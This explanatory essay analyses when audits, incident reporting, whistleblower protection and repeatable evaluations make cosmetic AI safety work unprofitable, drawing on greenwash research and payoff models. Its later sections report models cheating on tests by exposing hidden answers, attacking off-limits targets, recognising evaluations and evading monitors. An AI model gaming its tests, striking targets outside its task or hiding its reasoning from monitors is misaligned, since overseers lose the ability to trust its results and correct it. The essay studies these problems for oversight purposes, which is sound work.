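# Forms of verification that could make cosmetic AI safety investment unprofitable

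## What is cosmetic safety work, and why can it pay?

Companies that build large AI systems spend money on safety. They pay people to attack their models before release, a practice called red-teaming. They also test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, guard the model's files against theft, and publish reports on the results. Customers, investors, job applicants and governments consider this work when deciding which developers to trust, but few of them can judge how well it works. A developer can therefore earn their trust with work that only appears to lower the risk from its systems, as well as with work that does.

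Cosmetic safety work is spending and effort that a company chooses for how it looks and that has little effect on risk. Real safety work lowers the chance or size of harm from a developer's systems. Critics call the cosmetic kind "safety-washing", after "greenwashing", the older word for flattering environmental claims. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2025) warns that a company's internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

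Safety work is real if it lowers risk, whatever the motive, so a project that began in the marketing department can count. Work is cosmetic only if it is done for appearance and does little to lower risk. Both definitions describe activities, and one company can easily do both kinds of work in the same year.

### False claims, selective claims and sincere failures

Complaints about a developer's safety record often run together three things that call for different evidence.

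Sometimes a safety claim is false, as when a developer announces that outside experts tested a model before release but no such test took place. One document or witness can refute such claims, and the law on fraud and deceptive advertising already covers some of them.

More often the claim is true but leaves something out. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) argue in *Greenwash* that this is the typical complaint about corporate environmental claims, and they define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's record without fully disclosing the bad. In one of their examples, taken from a campaigners' list of 2003, the cruise line Royal Caribbean cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed the equipment on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. In another, electric utilities in the United States that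 joined a voluntary programme for reporting greenhouse gases reported reductions for 1995 to 2003 while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme cut theirs. The rules allowed companies to report on single successful projects without reporting their total emissions. An AI developer could similarly publish strong results for one kind of risk and nothing on another. Every statement would be true, and readers would need to know what was missing in order to object.

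Sincere safety work can also fail. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, tests the refusals and believes they work, but an attacker then finds a phrasing that the tests missed. If the safeguard lowered no risk, it was not real safety work in the sense above, but it was not cosmetic either, because the team did not choose it for appearances. Outsiders may find it hard to tell from cosmetic work, since in both cases they see a safeguard that failed. To distinguish the two, an investigator has to find out what the team knew and intended. A penalty on every visible failure would also punish sincere teams, sometimes including teams whose work did reduce risk but who had bad luck.

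### Reputation as insurance

The most obvious reason for a company to want credit for safety is that people prefer to buy from, work for and invest in companies they trust. Management scholars have described another reason, which applies when something goes wrong.

In *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, Godfrey (2005) sums up his argument as "good deeds earn chits." Under the common law, an offence requires both a harmful act and a guilty mind, and Godfrey proposes that the public judges companies in much the same way. After an accident, people ask whether the company intended the harm, knew of it, or was negligent or reckless. A record of good works serves as character evidence, so people are less likely to believe the company had a guilty mind and they punish it less severely.

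In this way the company protects the loyalty of its staff and customers, the trust of its suppliers and the tolerance of its regulators. Godfrey argues that ordinary insurers cannot cover these assets because each is specific to one company, nobody can measure the loss with any confidence, and companies sometimes cause the loss by deliberate decisions. So the company insures itself, with good works as the premium. Godfrey wrote about charitable giving, but he holds that his reasoning also applies to other voluntary spending for a social purpose. Safety work beyond what the law requires seems to fit that description.

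Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, reach a similar conclusion by a slightly different argument (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility). In their account, investors and regulators judge where the cause of an accident falls between "bad luck" and "bad management". In 2007, for example, the toymaker Mattel had to recall millions of toys because of lead paint. The damage would last for years if the public blamed careless supervision of suppliers, but would be much smaller if people saw an honest mistake that a diligent firm could also make. A firm's past conduct influences this judgment, and it can also influence whom a regulator with a small budget decides to pursue.

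The premium looks like waste in most years. Minor and Morgan counted about 15 product recalls a year among S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2006, which gives each firm roughly a 3% chance of a recall in a given year. They compare the spending to earthquake insurance in San Francisco, which would seem a terrible purchase to anyone who studied only the years without an earthquake.

Godfrey also takes a spending rule from the economics of insurance. A company should pay for goodwill up to the point where its wealth with that protection equals its expected wealth without it. In the simplest case, that limit is the chance of a damaging event multiplied by the value the event would destroy. The rule doesn't require the good works to make the event less likely, so a company could buy the protection without reducing the danger.

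Some companies appear to take up responsible projects to offset irresponsible conduct. Kotchen and Moon (2011) tested this hypothesis in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* and found general support for it. Studies disagree over whether such projects protect a firm after a crisis, but a manager who expects them to has enough reason to fund them.

### Why both kinds of work earn the same credit

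Real safety work gives the company this protection too, and it also reduces accidents. But it tends to cost more, because it may mean delaying a release or giving up a product. Much of the harm from an AI accident could also fall on people outside the company, in which case the developer doesn't get the full benefit of preventing it. Cosmetic work can therefore be more profitable unless outsiders place more trust in companies that do real work.

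Outsiders can do so only if they can tell the difference. Minor and Morgan divide responsible conduct into doing good, such as charitable gifts, and avoiding harm, such as refusing a cheap supplier with bad labour practices. Doing good is visible and easy to count. For that reason, they write, "bad managers can easily pool with good ones". Bad managers copy the visible deeds and publicise them, and observers cannot tell the two groups apart. Avoiding harm takes investigation and constant attention, so it is harder to imitate, but it is also harder to see. A company that turns down the cheap supplier gives up a saving, and its accounts don't record savings it never made. In AI the equivalent might be a developer's decision not to release a model. That decision could matter more than any published report, and the public might never hear of it.

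Suppose an outsider sees a sign of safety, such as a published safety report, and wants to know the odds that the developer does real safety work rather than cosmetic work. Those odds equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how often developers that do real work show the sign, divided by how often developers that do cosmetic work show it. If both kinds of developer always publish a report, seeing one doesn't change the odds. The outsider can then only give every developer the same average credit, which is more than cosmetic work deserves and less than real work deserves. The extra money spent on real work therefore earns no extra trust.

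Young fields are especially open to cosmetic safety work. Godfrey argues that goodwill matters most when the other evidence about a company's character is ambiguous, for instance because legal standards are undeveloped or ethical norms are disputed. Both are true of AI safety. On his account, though, a company's good works count against it if people come to believe that it wants "to be seen as good without actually being good", so cosmetic work is safe for the company only as long as nobody finds out.

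### The bug bounties of 2023 and 2024

The White House's voluntary AI commitments show how a company can meet a promise to the letter. Seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the eight commitments in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. One commitment concerned bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find software flaws and report them responsibly. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) let signatories choose between setting up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, and adding their AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes. A company could read the second option as permission to pay for reports of conventional security holes in its AI products and pay nothing to someone who showed that the model would help a criminal.

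Several did something close to this. A year after the signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported an assessment by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked developers' safety practices. The commitment was worded so loosely that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met it, even though they excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and ways of getting a model to help with misuse. OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models altogether, which the article counted as breaking the commitment.

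The bounty announcements in these cases were true but incomplete. It is harder to say whether the bounties were cosmetic in the strict sense. Paying for reports of security holes does lower some risk, and a company may have had practical reasons for keeping jailbreak reports in a separate channel, but outsiders could not see why it did so.

Even careful researchers had trouble judging from public records which companies deserved credit for safety work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score for outside reporting of flaws was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero, though companies may have done more than they disclosed. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6%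 of them. Vague wording in the commitments was a main source of disagreement. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only seven earned the point for a forum that shares information about risks. Meta received credit for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to reward constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them, which is a defensible scoring rule but gives the kind of credit that cosmetic work is designed to earn.

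OpenAI has since widened its programme with a public Safety Bug Bounty, opened on March 25, 2026, that accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even when they involve no security flaw (OpenAI 2026). General jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, and the company runs private campaigns for particular harms. Infosecurity Magazine adds that OpenAI may still reward, case by case, a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a workable fix. For biological risks, OpenAI made an earlier bounty a continuing private programme, starting with its model GPT-5.6, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. These changes answer much of the earlier criticism of OpenAI, although the public is likely to learn less from a private programme than from an open one.

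The 2023 commitments were public, so a critic could notice the "or". But Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its newer framework for vetting advanced models before release. Participation in that framework is also voluntary.

### Five levers

Cosmetic safety work pays a company less when exposure is more likely or costs the company more. Exposure here means an adverse finding, which is a public result that makes a company's safety work look hollow. The chance and cost of exposure help determine the payoff gap, which is the company's payoff from real safety work minus its payoff from cosmetic safety work. Five levers could change the gap, four mainly by raising the chance of exposure and one mainly by raising its cost.

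- Auditors with inside access examine what the public cannot see, such as unreleased models, training records, internal documents and staff, which raises the chance of exposure.
- Compulsory incident reporting obliges developers to tell an authority when specified things go wrong, and it raises the chance that a weak safeguard comes to light after it fails.
- Protected disclosure lets workers report risk or wrongdoing under a law or contract that forbids retaliation, so exposure becomes likelier because more of the people who know can afford to speak.
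- Repeatable external evaluation means a safety test specified so fully that another team can run it and compare results, which raises the chance that someone catches a flattering number.
- Legal liability makes a company pay for harm or for breaking a rule, and it mainly raises the cost of exposure.

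## When does checking make real safety work the more profitable choice?

Checking favours real safety work only if it produces adverse findings more often for cosmetic work than for real work. A company that expects the same bad headlines from either kind will choose the cheaper one. A small payoff model gives the size of the difference that checking has to make.

### The payoff gap

Suppose a developer must choose between real and cosmetic safety work for the coming year. Either choice earns it the same reputation, worth B. Real work costs cR, and cosmetic work costs a smaller amount, cC. If nobody checks the work and the developer pays for none of the harm from accidents, it earns B − cR from real work and B − cC from cosmetic work.

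As a hypothetical example, let B be $300 million, cR $120 million and cC $20 million. Without checking, cosmetic work earns $280 million and real work earns $180 million.

Now suppose somebody checks. Cosmetic work draws an adverse finding with probability qC, the exposure probability. Real work can draw one too, because an auditor may misread a record or a genuine safeguard may fail in public. This happens with probability qR, the false-alarm probability. Either finding costs the company L, the exposure loss. Checking therefore lowers the average payoff of cosmetic work by qC × L and that of real work by qR × L.

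Accidents matter as well. Let hC and hR be the chances of a serious accident under cosmetic and real work, and let D be the part of the harm that the company itself pays for. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives the payoff gap:

payoff gap = (qC − qR)L + (hC − hR)D − (cR − cC)

Real safety work is more profitable when the gain from checking, (qC − qR)L, plus the gain from fewer accidents, (hC − hR)D, exceeds the extra cost of real work. The examples below set D to zero, as if people outside the company bore the whole loss from an accident and no court made the company pay.

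B cancels out of the formula. If the public valued safety twice as highly, both kinds of work would earn more by the same amount, and cosmetic work would still be more profitable.

If L is $1 billion, qC is 0.3 and qR is 0.1, cosmetic work earns 300 − 20 − 300, or −$20 million, and real work earns 300 − 120 − 100, or $80 million. The payoff gap has moved from −$100 million to +$100 million. The $1 billion is also illustrative, since the real loss depends on how customers, investors and governments react.

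If the checkers then become less careful and qR rises to 0.25, real work loses $70 million. Cosmetic work still loses $20 million, because the checkers expose as much of it as before, so the company is again better off with cosmetic work.

### Silence as a third option

A company facing those careless checkers can do better than either by making no safety claims and doing no voluntary safety work. It then earns no reputation, spends nothing and gives critics nothing to debunk, so its payoff is $0, compared with −$20 million and −$70 million. The checking would end cosmetic safety work without producing any real safety work.

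Checking therefore has to make real work more profitable than both cosmetic work and silence. When D is zero, real work is more profitable than cosmetic work only if qC − qR exceeds (cR − cC)/L, which is 0.1, or ten percentage points, with these numbers. It is more profitable than silence only if qR is below (B − cR)/L, which is 0.18.

Raising the exposure loss, L, makes real work more attractive relative to cosmetic work but less attractive relative to silence. When qC is 0.3 and qR is 0.1, real work is more profitable than cosmetic work once L exceeds $500 million, but it is more profitable than silence only while L stays below $1.8 billion. A larger loss would drive careful developers into silence along with careless ones.

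With a false alarm rate of 0.25, no exposure loss L makes real work the most profitable choice. L would have to be above $2 billion for real work to beat cosmetic work and below $720 million for real work to beat silence. In general, a workable L exists only if qC/qR is greater than (B − cC)/(B − cR), the ratio of the two unchecked payoffs, which here is 280/180, or about 1.56. The careful checkers have a qC/qR of 3, and the careless ones have 1.2. An outsider should also multiply the odds of cosmetic work by qC/qR after an adverse finding, so the condition means that harsher consequences cannot make up for findings that carry too little information.

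Punishing developers for silence helps only when somebody can judge what they say. Suppose that customers or a disclosure law made silence cost a developer $100 million. With careless checkers, the developer would lose $70 million by doing real work and $20 million by doing cosmetic work, so it would go back to cosmetic work.

### Combining several checks

A government that doubts any single check might run several. Suppose it runs three, perhaps an inside audit, an incident-reporting rule and an outside test, each with a qC of 0.2 and a qR of 0.05. Suppose also that the checks are independent, meaning that for a company doing a given kind of work, the result of one check doesn't help predict the results of the others.

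If the public acts on any one adverse finding, cosmetic work must pass all three checks to avoid exposure. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so its probability of exposure is 0.488. Real work passes all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857, so its probability of a false alarm is 0.143. Multiplying the difference, 0.345, by L gives $345 million, far more than the $100 million of extra cost.

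If the public waits until at least two checks agree, the exposure probability falls to 0.104 and the false-alarm probability to 0.007. The difference between these probabilities, multiplied by L, is about $97 million. That is about $3 million less than the extra cost of real work, so cosmetic work is more profitable. The table adds a single check and a set of four for comparison. Its last column gives the range of L in which real work is more profitable than both cosmetic work and silence.

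| Rule for acting | qC | qR | Cosmetic payoff | Real payoff | Payoff gap | Workable range of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.200 | 0.050 | $80m | $130m | +$50m | $0.67bn to $3.6bn |
| Any of three | 0.488 | 0.143 | −$208m | $37m | +$245m | $0.29bn to $1.26bn |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.007 | $176m | $173m | −$3m | $1.03bn to $24.8bn |
| Any of four | 0.590 | 0.185 | −$310m | −$5m | +$305m | $0.25bn to $0.97bn |

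Acting on a finding from any check creates a wide payoff gap between real and cosmetic safety work, but each added check also brings more false alarms. Real work earns $130 million under one check and $37 million under three. Under four it loses money, so the careful developer goes silent. A wider gap is therefore not always an improvement.

Waiting for two of the three checks to agree protects careful developers almost completely but lets nine out of ten cosmetic ones through. In this example, the rule narrowly fails to make real safety work more profitable, since L would only need to be $1.03 billion. L might well be higher under this rule, because people have more reason to believe the result. Cosmetic work is about 14 times as likely as real work to draw at least two findings out of three, but only 3.4 times as likely to draw at least one. The rule also does much better with stronger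 checks. If each check exposed cosmetic work 60% of the time, at least two out of three would do so in about 65% of cases, and the false alarm rate would still be 0.7%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an auditor, an incident investigator and an outside tester may all rely on records the company supplies or look for the same well-known weaknesses. If their results always agree, three checks are no better than one, and the gap under the any-finding rule shrinks from $245 million to $50 million.

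The result can be worse if the company designs its cosmetic work to pass the checks it knows about, so that work that fools one checker fools all three. False alarms might still be independent, because they come from unrelated mistakes. The probability of exposure would then stay at 0.2 while the probability of a false alarm rose to 0.143. The payoff gap would be −$43 million, so adding two checks would have made cosmetic work the better choice. A new check is most valuable when it uses evidence that the company does not control and that existing checks do not cover.

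### Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash

Firms can stay silent for reasons other than false alarms. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, some firms stay silent even though the activist who checks them never punishes a firm wrongly.

Their firm has two activities that affect the environment. Each activity succeeds with probability r and otherwise fails. A success is worth u to the firm's market value, and a failure is worth the smaller amount d. The manager has probability θ of learning each activity's outcome. He can publish what he learns or withhold it, but he can't lie, because outsiders can verify whatever he publishes. Investors know r and θ and value the firm rationally based on what it discloses. The manager wants to maximize that value.

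The activist investigates when the firm announces one success and says nothing about the other activity. The investigation has probability α of producing proof of what the manager knew. If the proof shows that he was hiding a failure, the activist runs a campaign that imposes a penalty P on the firm. A firm that admits a failure or announces nothing faces no penalty.

Only a manager who knows of one success and one failure has a difficult decision. He can report both, report only the success, which is greenwash, or report neither. If there is no penalty, he always greenwashes. When the expected penalty αP is small compared with u − d, the most that greenwash could gain, his choice depends on what investors already expect. A firm with a low r tends to report both, because the success surprises investors and they would have assumed the failure anyway. A firm with a high r tends to report neither,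 because one more success adds little and admitting a failure would hurt it a lot. Firms in between are the most inclined to greenwash.

A higher expected penalty, αP, always reduces greenwash. Once αP reaches u − d, greenwash disappears, and firms with r below 1/(2 − θ) report everything while those above it report nothing. Pressure makes firms with worse prospects more open, but it can make firms with good prospects "clam up", as Lyon and Maxwell put it, especially if they know little about their own impacts.

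A numerical example shows why the firm's knowledge of its own results matters. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, r is 0.8, and the penalty is high enough to rule out greenwash. A manager with one success and one failure gets a valuation of 1 if he reports both. If investors believe that the firm learns only half of its results, they mostly attribute silence to ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas then give a silent firm a value of about 1.27, so the manager stays silent. If investors believe that the firm learns 90% of its results, they suspect that silence hides bad news. A silent firm would then be worth only about 0.57, so he reports both results.

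An environmental management system, a set of procedures for measuring a firm's impacts, therefore makes outside pressure more effective. As θ approaches 1, firms with mixed records disclose fully. But in the model a firm has no reason to install such a system, because better knowledge removes its excuse for silence. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments may have to push firms to adopt one. In AI, a developer with a good reputation and a limited testing programme would be the most likely to go silent under pressure, and a rule requiring it to test its models would make that silence harder to excuse.

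Lyon and Maxwell's model covers only disclosure, taking the firm's environmental record as given. They leave how firms choose projects to later research. The model can support the claim that pressure leads firms to withhold some flattering reports, but it gives no reason to expect more real work.

### How companies respond to scrutiny

Some evidence fits the prediction that firms with something to answer for disclose more under scrutiny. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Patten, which found that the major oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to the environment after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989. Exxon had to describe the spill to its shareholders, but other companies also wrote more. The longer coverage was not necessarily more complete.

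*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured completeness more directly. It covered 4,750 public companies, headquartered in 45 countries, over the years 2004 to 2007. In an earlier manuscript, Marquis and Toffel explain the measure with an imaginary railway that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them. The railway has disclosed 81% of the relevant items, but those 22 pollutants account for only 51% of its environmental damage. Its selective disclosure score is the difference, 0.30. A company that published only its most harmful items would have a negative score.

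Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective. When environmental performance was one standard deviation lower, the selectivity score was nearly half a standard deviation lower. The three researchers attribute this to scrutiny in their own summary, *Environmental disclosure* (2016). Heavy polluters have more to gain from greenwash, but regulators and campaigners watch them more closely.

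The findings on countries are weaker. In the manuscript, Marquis and Toffel found no overall relation between selective disclosure and either the number of environmental groups per head in a company's home country or that country's civil liberties and political rights. Both were associated with less selective disclosure mainly among the heavier polluters. This makes sense if campaigners spend their limited time on the most obvious targets. If the same holds for AI, general public interest in safety would do little to discipline a developer that nobody is watching in particular.

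The measure has two weaknesses. First, a cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low (good) score, because those emissions account for most of its damage. Heavy polluters may therefore score well partly because some are in industries where one well-known pollutant dominates, although the researchers controlled for industry. Second, a company that discloses nothing scores 0, the same as a company that discloses everything. Leaving out the silent companies barely changed the results, so among companies that disclosed anything, the more damaging ones were more candid. But the study can't show how many companies disclosed nothing because of scrutiny.

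In *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, Khan, Acuti and colleagues compared the online content of 300 hotels with their sustainability ratings. They found that greenhushing, or playing down one's environmental efforts, was widespread, especially among the less sustainable hotels. In interviews, 16 marketers in service businesses said they were cautious because they feared accusations of greenwashing and lacked confidence in their own practices. The second reason is consistent with Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which firms that know little about their results go quiet. The finding that the weaker hotels were quieter fits the model less well, although in it a firm with only bad news also stays silent.

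Companies also understate what they do for reasons unrelated to checking. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, studied electric utilities in the American voluntary greenhouse gas programme. Many exaggerated their emission cuts, but many others reported less than they had achieved. Growing utilities, which needed permits and local goodwill, tended to exaggerate. Utilities with low profits in newly deregulated markets tended to understate, and Kim and Lyon suggest that these utilities feared shareholders would see green spending as waste. Outside scrutiny weakened the effects of both growth and profits. An AI developer short of money might likewise prefer not to advertise a costly delay, in which case B would be smaller for real work than for cosmetic work.

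How much a company loses by withholding information depends on who notices. Economists have shown that a firm will disclose information if its audience knows the firm has it and assumes the worst whenever it is missing. Ordinary buyers seem less suspicious. *Mind The (Information) Gap*, a study of what marketers choose to leave out, is part of a body of research suggesting that consumers are less bothered by missing information than they should be. Withholding information also harms people outside the company. The University of Bath's *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (2025) argues that such silence limits the exchange of ideas. A safety team that stops publishing its methods deprives other developers of them, and the payoff model does not include that loss.

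### What the payoff model leaves out

In the model, the exposure probability is a fixed property of the checks, but a company can spend money to lower it. With L at $1 billion, each percentage point off qC is worth $10 million to a company doing cosmetic work. In the earlier example of careful checkers, qC is 0.3 and qR is 0.1. If $50 million spent on tidier records and well-rehearsed staff cut qC to 0.15, cosmetic work would earn $80 million, the same as real work. If the same reduction cost less, cosmetic work would be more profitable. A higher exposure loss also raises the return on concealment, since each point is worth $20 million when L is $2 billion. Careful developers can also spend money to lower qR, for example by documenting their decisions, but a checker may have trouble telling honest documentation from documentation meant to conceal cosmetic work.

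The model also covers only one year, whereas repeated checks build up a record. If a single check each year has a qC of 0.2 and a qR of 0.05, and its results are independent from year to year, a developer doing real work has a 77% chance of getting through five years without an adverse finding, and one doing cosmetic work has a 33% chance. An outsider who initially thought real and cosmetic work equally likely should, after five clean years, think real work 2.4 times as likely. If customers and investors responded to such records, real work would earn a larger B than cosmetic work, and the payoff gap would widen without a higher penalty. But about 23% of developers that did real work throughout would have had at least one false alarm by then, and a manager who expects to leave in two years may not care about a five-year record.

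In the model, the company chooses one kind of work, but an actual company might do real work on the risks that checkers examine and cosmetic work on the rest. The formula would then apply to each risk separately, and a high average rate of exposure could hide a risk for which qC is close to zero. Lyon and Maxwell suggest studying a related problem, which is whether firms favour projects that are likely to succeed but do little good. A developer could spend its safety budget on problems it already knows how to solve. The results would be genuine and would pass any check of their accuracy, but the harder problems would go unfunded.

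## What if the company cannot tell whether its own safety work is effective?

In the payoff model, a company knows whether its safety work is real or cosmetic. In practice, it knows what it spent and what its staff did, but it often can't tell whether the risk fell. This uncertainty affects which checks outsiders can rely on and how much the company gains by examining its own work.

### Why safety is hard to see from inside

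A record without accidents is weak evidence that a company's safety work is effective, even if the company notices every accident, and some companies have noticed theirs late. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1% with real safety work and 3% with cosmetic work. The probability of a year without an accident is then 0.99 with real work and 0.97 with cosmetic work, so one such year raises the odds that the work is real by only about 2%. Ten such years raise the odds by 23%, and tripling them would take 54 years. A single accident cuts the odds to a third of what they were.

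Tests give a company many more observations, but the worst harms may be too rare to appear in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a test in which Astra redid, in simulation, the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. An automated monitor graded misconduct from 0 to 4, and no run reached level 4, misconduct as part of a broader plan. But if the true rate were one in 18,000, a test of that size would still have a 5% chance of finding no case. A developer whose model handled 10 million tasks a day could therefore find no cases in the test and still have about 550 a day in use. Even this calculation assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that customers' tasks resemble the staff's, and OpenAI warns that internal and external use differ.

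A test also covers only the situations that somebody thought to build. In another test, OpenAI planted a honeypot, a tempting but off-limits target, in very hard hacking exercises. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a similar situation, in which simulated internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

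Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to use test results to learn much about how a model will behave in other settings. But he doesn't dismiss the results, and he thinks researchers now have fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

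### Models that recognise a test

The institute was unsure how to interpret the result, because Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. The figures would overstate the danger of a model that attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and it can distort good results as well as bad ones.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Later models seem to recognise tests more often, though researchers measure this in different ways. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly because of this, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial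 evidence for or against the model's alignment. These percentages are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic describes its model Mythos 5's awareness of tests as significant and "not always verbalized".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability more directly by asking 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted.

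Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous peralice, describes a tentative experiment with a single test environment. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little effect on open-weight models' answers.

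Recognizing a test can even make a model score worse. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in an OpenAI test and in similar real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought it measured resistance to malicious planted instructions, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. The real cases only approximately matched the tests, but the result suggests that a developer can't correct its test scores simply by lowering them.

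### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

These difficulties remain even when a developer gives evaluators generous access. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It measures capability, which developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents.

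Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

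METR found the visible misconduct somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra did show much less on most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. The improvement may well be real, but better concealment would produce some of the same figures.

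### Inputs, process and outcomes

When a company claims that its safety work is good, an outsider can check the inputs (the staff, computing power and money that went into the work), the process (whether the company did what it promised) and the outcomes (whether the risk fell).

The Astra system card contains claims of each kind. OpenAI writes that it monitors all of the model's outside use of tools for misconduct, at "significant compute cost", which is partly a claim about inputs. Payroll and computing records could confirm this claim and prove that the company gave something up, but they would not prove that the spending helped.

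Input checks can still change the payoff gap by reducing the cost advantage of cosmetic work. If customers gave credit only to companies that spent $120 million, the cost of real work in the running example, cosmetic work would lose its $100 million advantage. But the company could relabel other spending, for example by counting ordinary security engineers as safety staff or describing computing power it needed anyway as safety research. If it relabeled $100 million this way, cosmetic work would still add only $20 million to its costs.

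OpenAI also writes that it paused internal work on Astra that did not comply with its new safeguards. An auditor could check this process claim by comparing the date of the rule with the logs, which would show clearly whether the company kept its word. A company can defeat this kind of check by promising little, as some did with their bug bounties, by running the promised test in a form that it expects to pass, or by writing the paperwork afterwards.

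Outcome claims come closest to what the public wants to know. In the simulation of coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misconduct, about half of Sol's 73. This is good evidence of improvement on those tasks if the monitor is accurate. But a company can choose flattering tasks, train a model on material close to the test, or pick a lenient grader. It can also mislead itself unintentionally. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions.

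The people who supply the data also have an interest in the result. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate, where he collected figures from factories for a computer model that would help allocate investment. Factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. After some months, he decided that the project was misguided because the data were unreliable, for both technical and strategic reasons.

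### Which signals should carry a penalty?

Holmström's best-known result, from *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), is a rule for choosing among such measures. In its model, an employer, or principal, cannot see an agent's effort, only an outcome that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The agent's pay should also depend on a further signal only if that signal adds information about effort beyond what the outcome already reveals.

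Let a be effort, x the outcome and y the further signal. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a). Effort then appears only in h, which doesn't depend on y, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. If the probability can't be written this way, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off.

One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine may also stop because of a component he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the repairman should receive more when the fault lay outside his control. The 2016 lecture adds an insurance case in which precautions affect only the chance of a burglary. The customer should then pay a fixed amount towards any burglary, however much the thieves take, because the size of the loss adds no evidence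 about precautions beyond the burglary itself.

For AI, this means that a penalty meant to encourage effort should depend on a signal only if real effort changes how likely the signal is. A skipped test or an ignored warning is much better evidence of low effort than a safeguard's failure against an attack nobody could have foreseen. The size of an accident should affect the penalty only where safety work could have limited the damage, though victims may have a separate claim to compensation.

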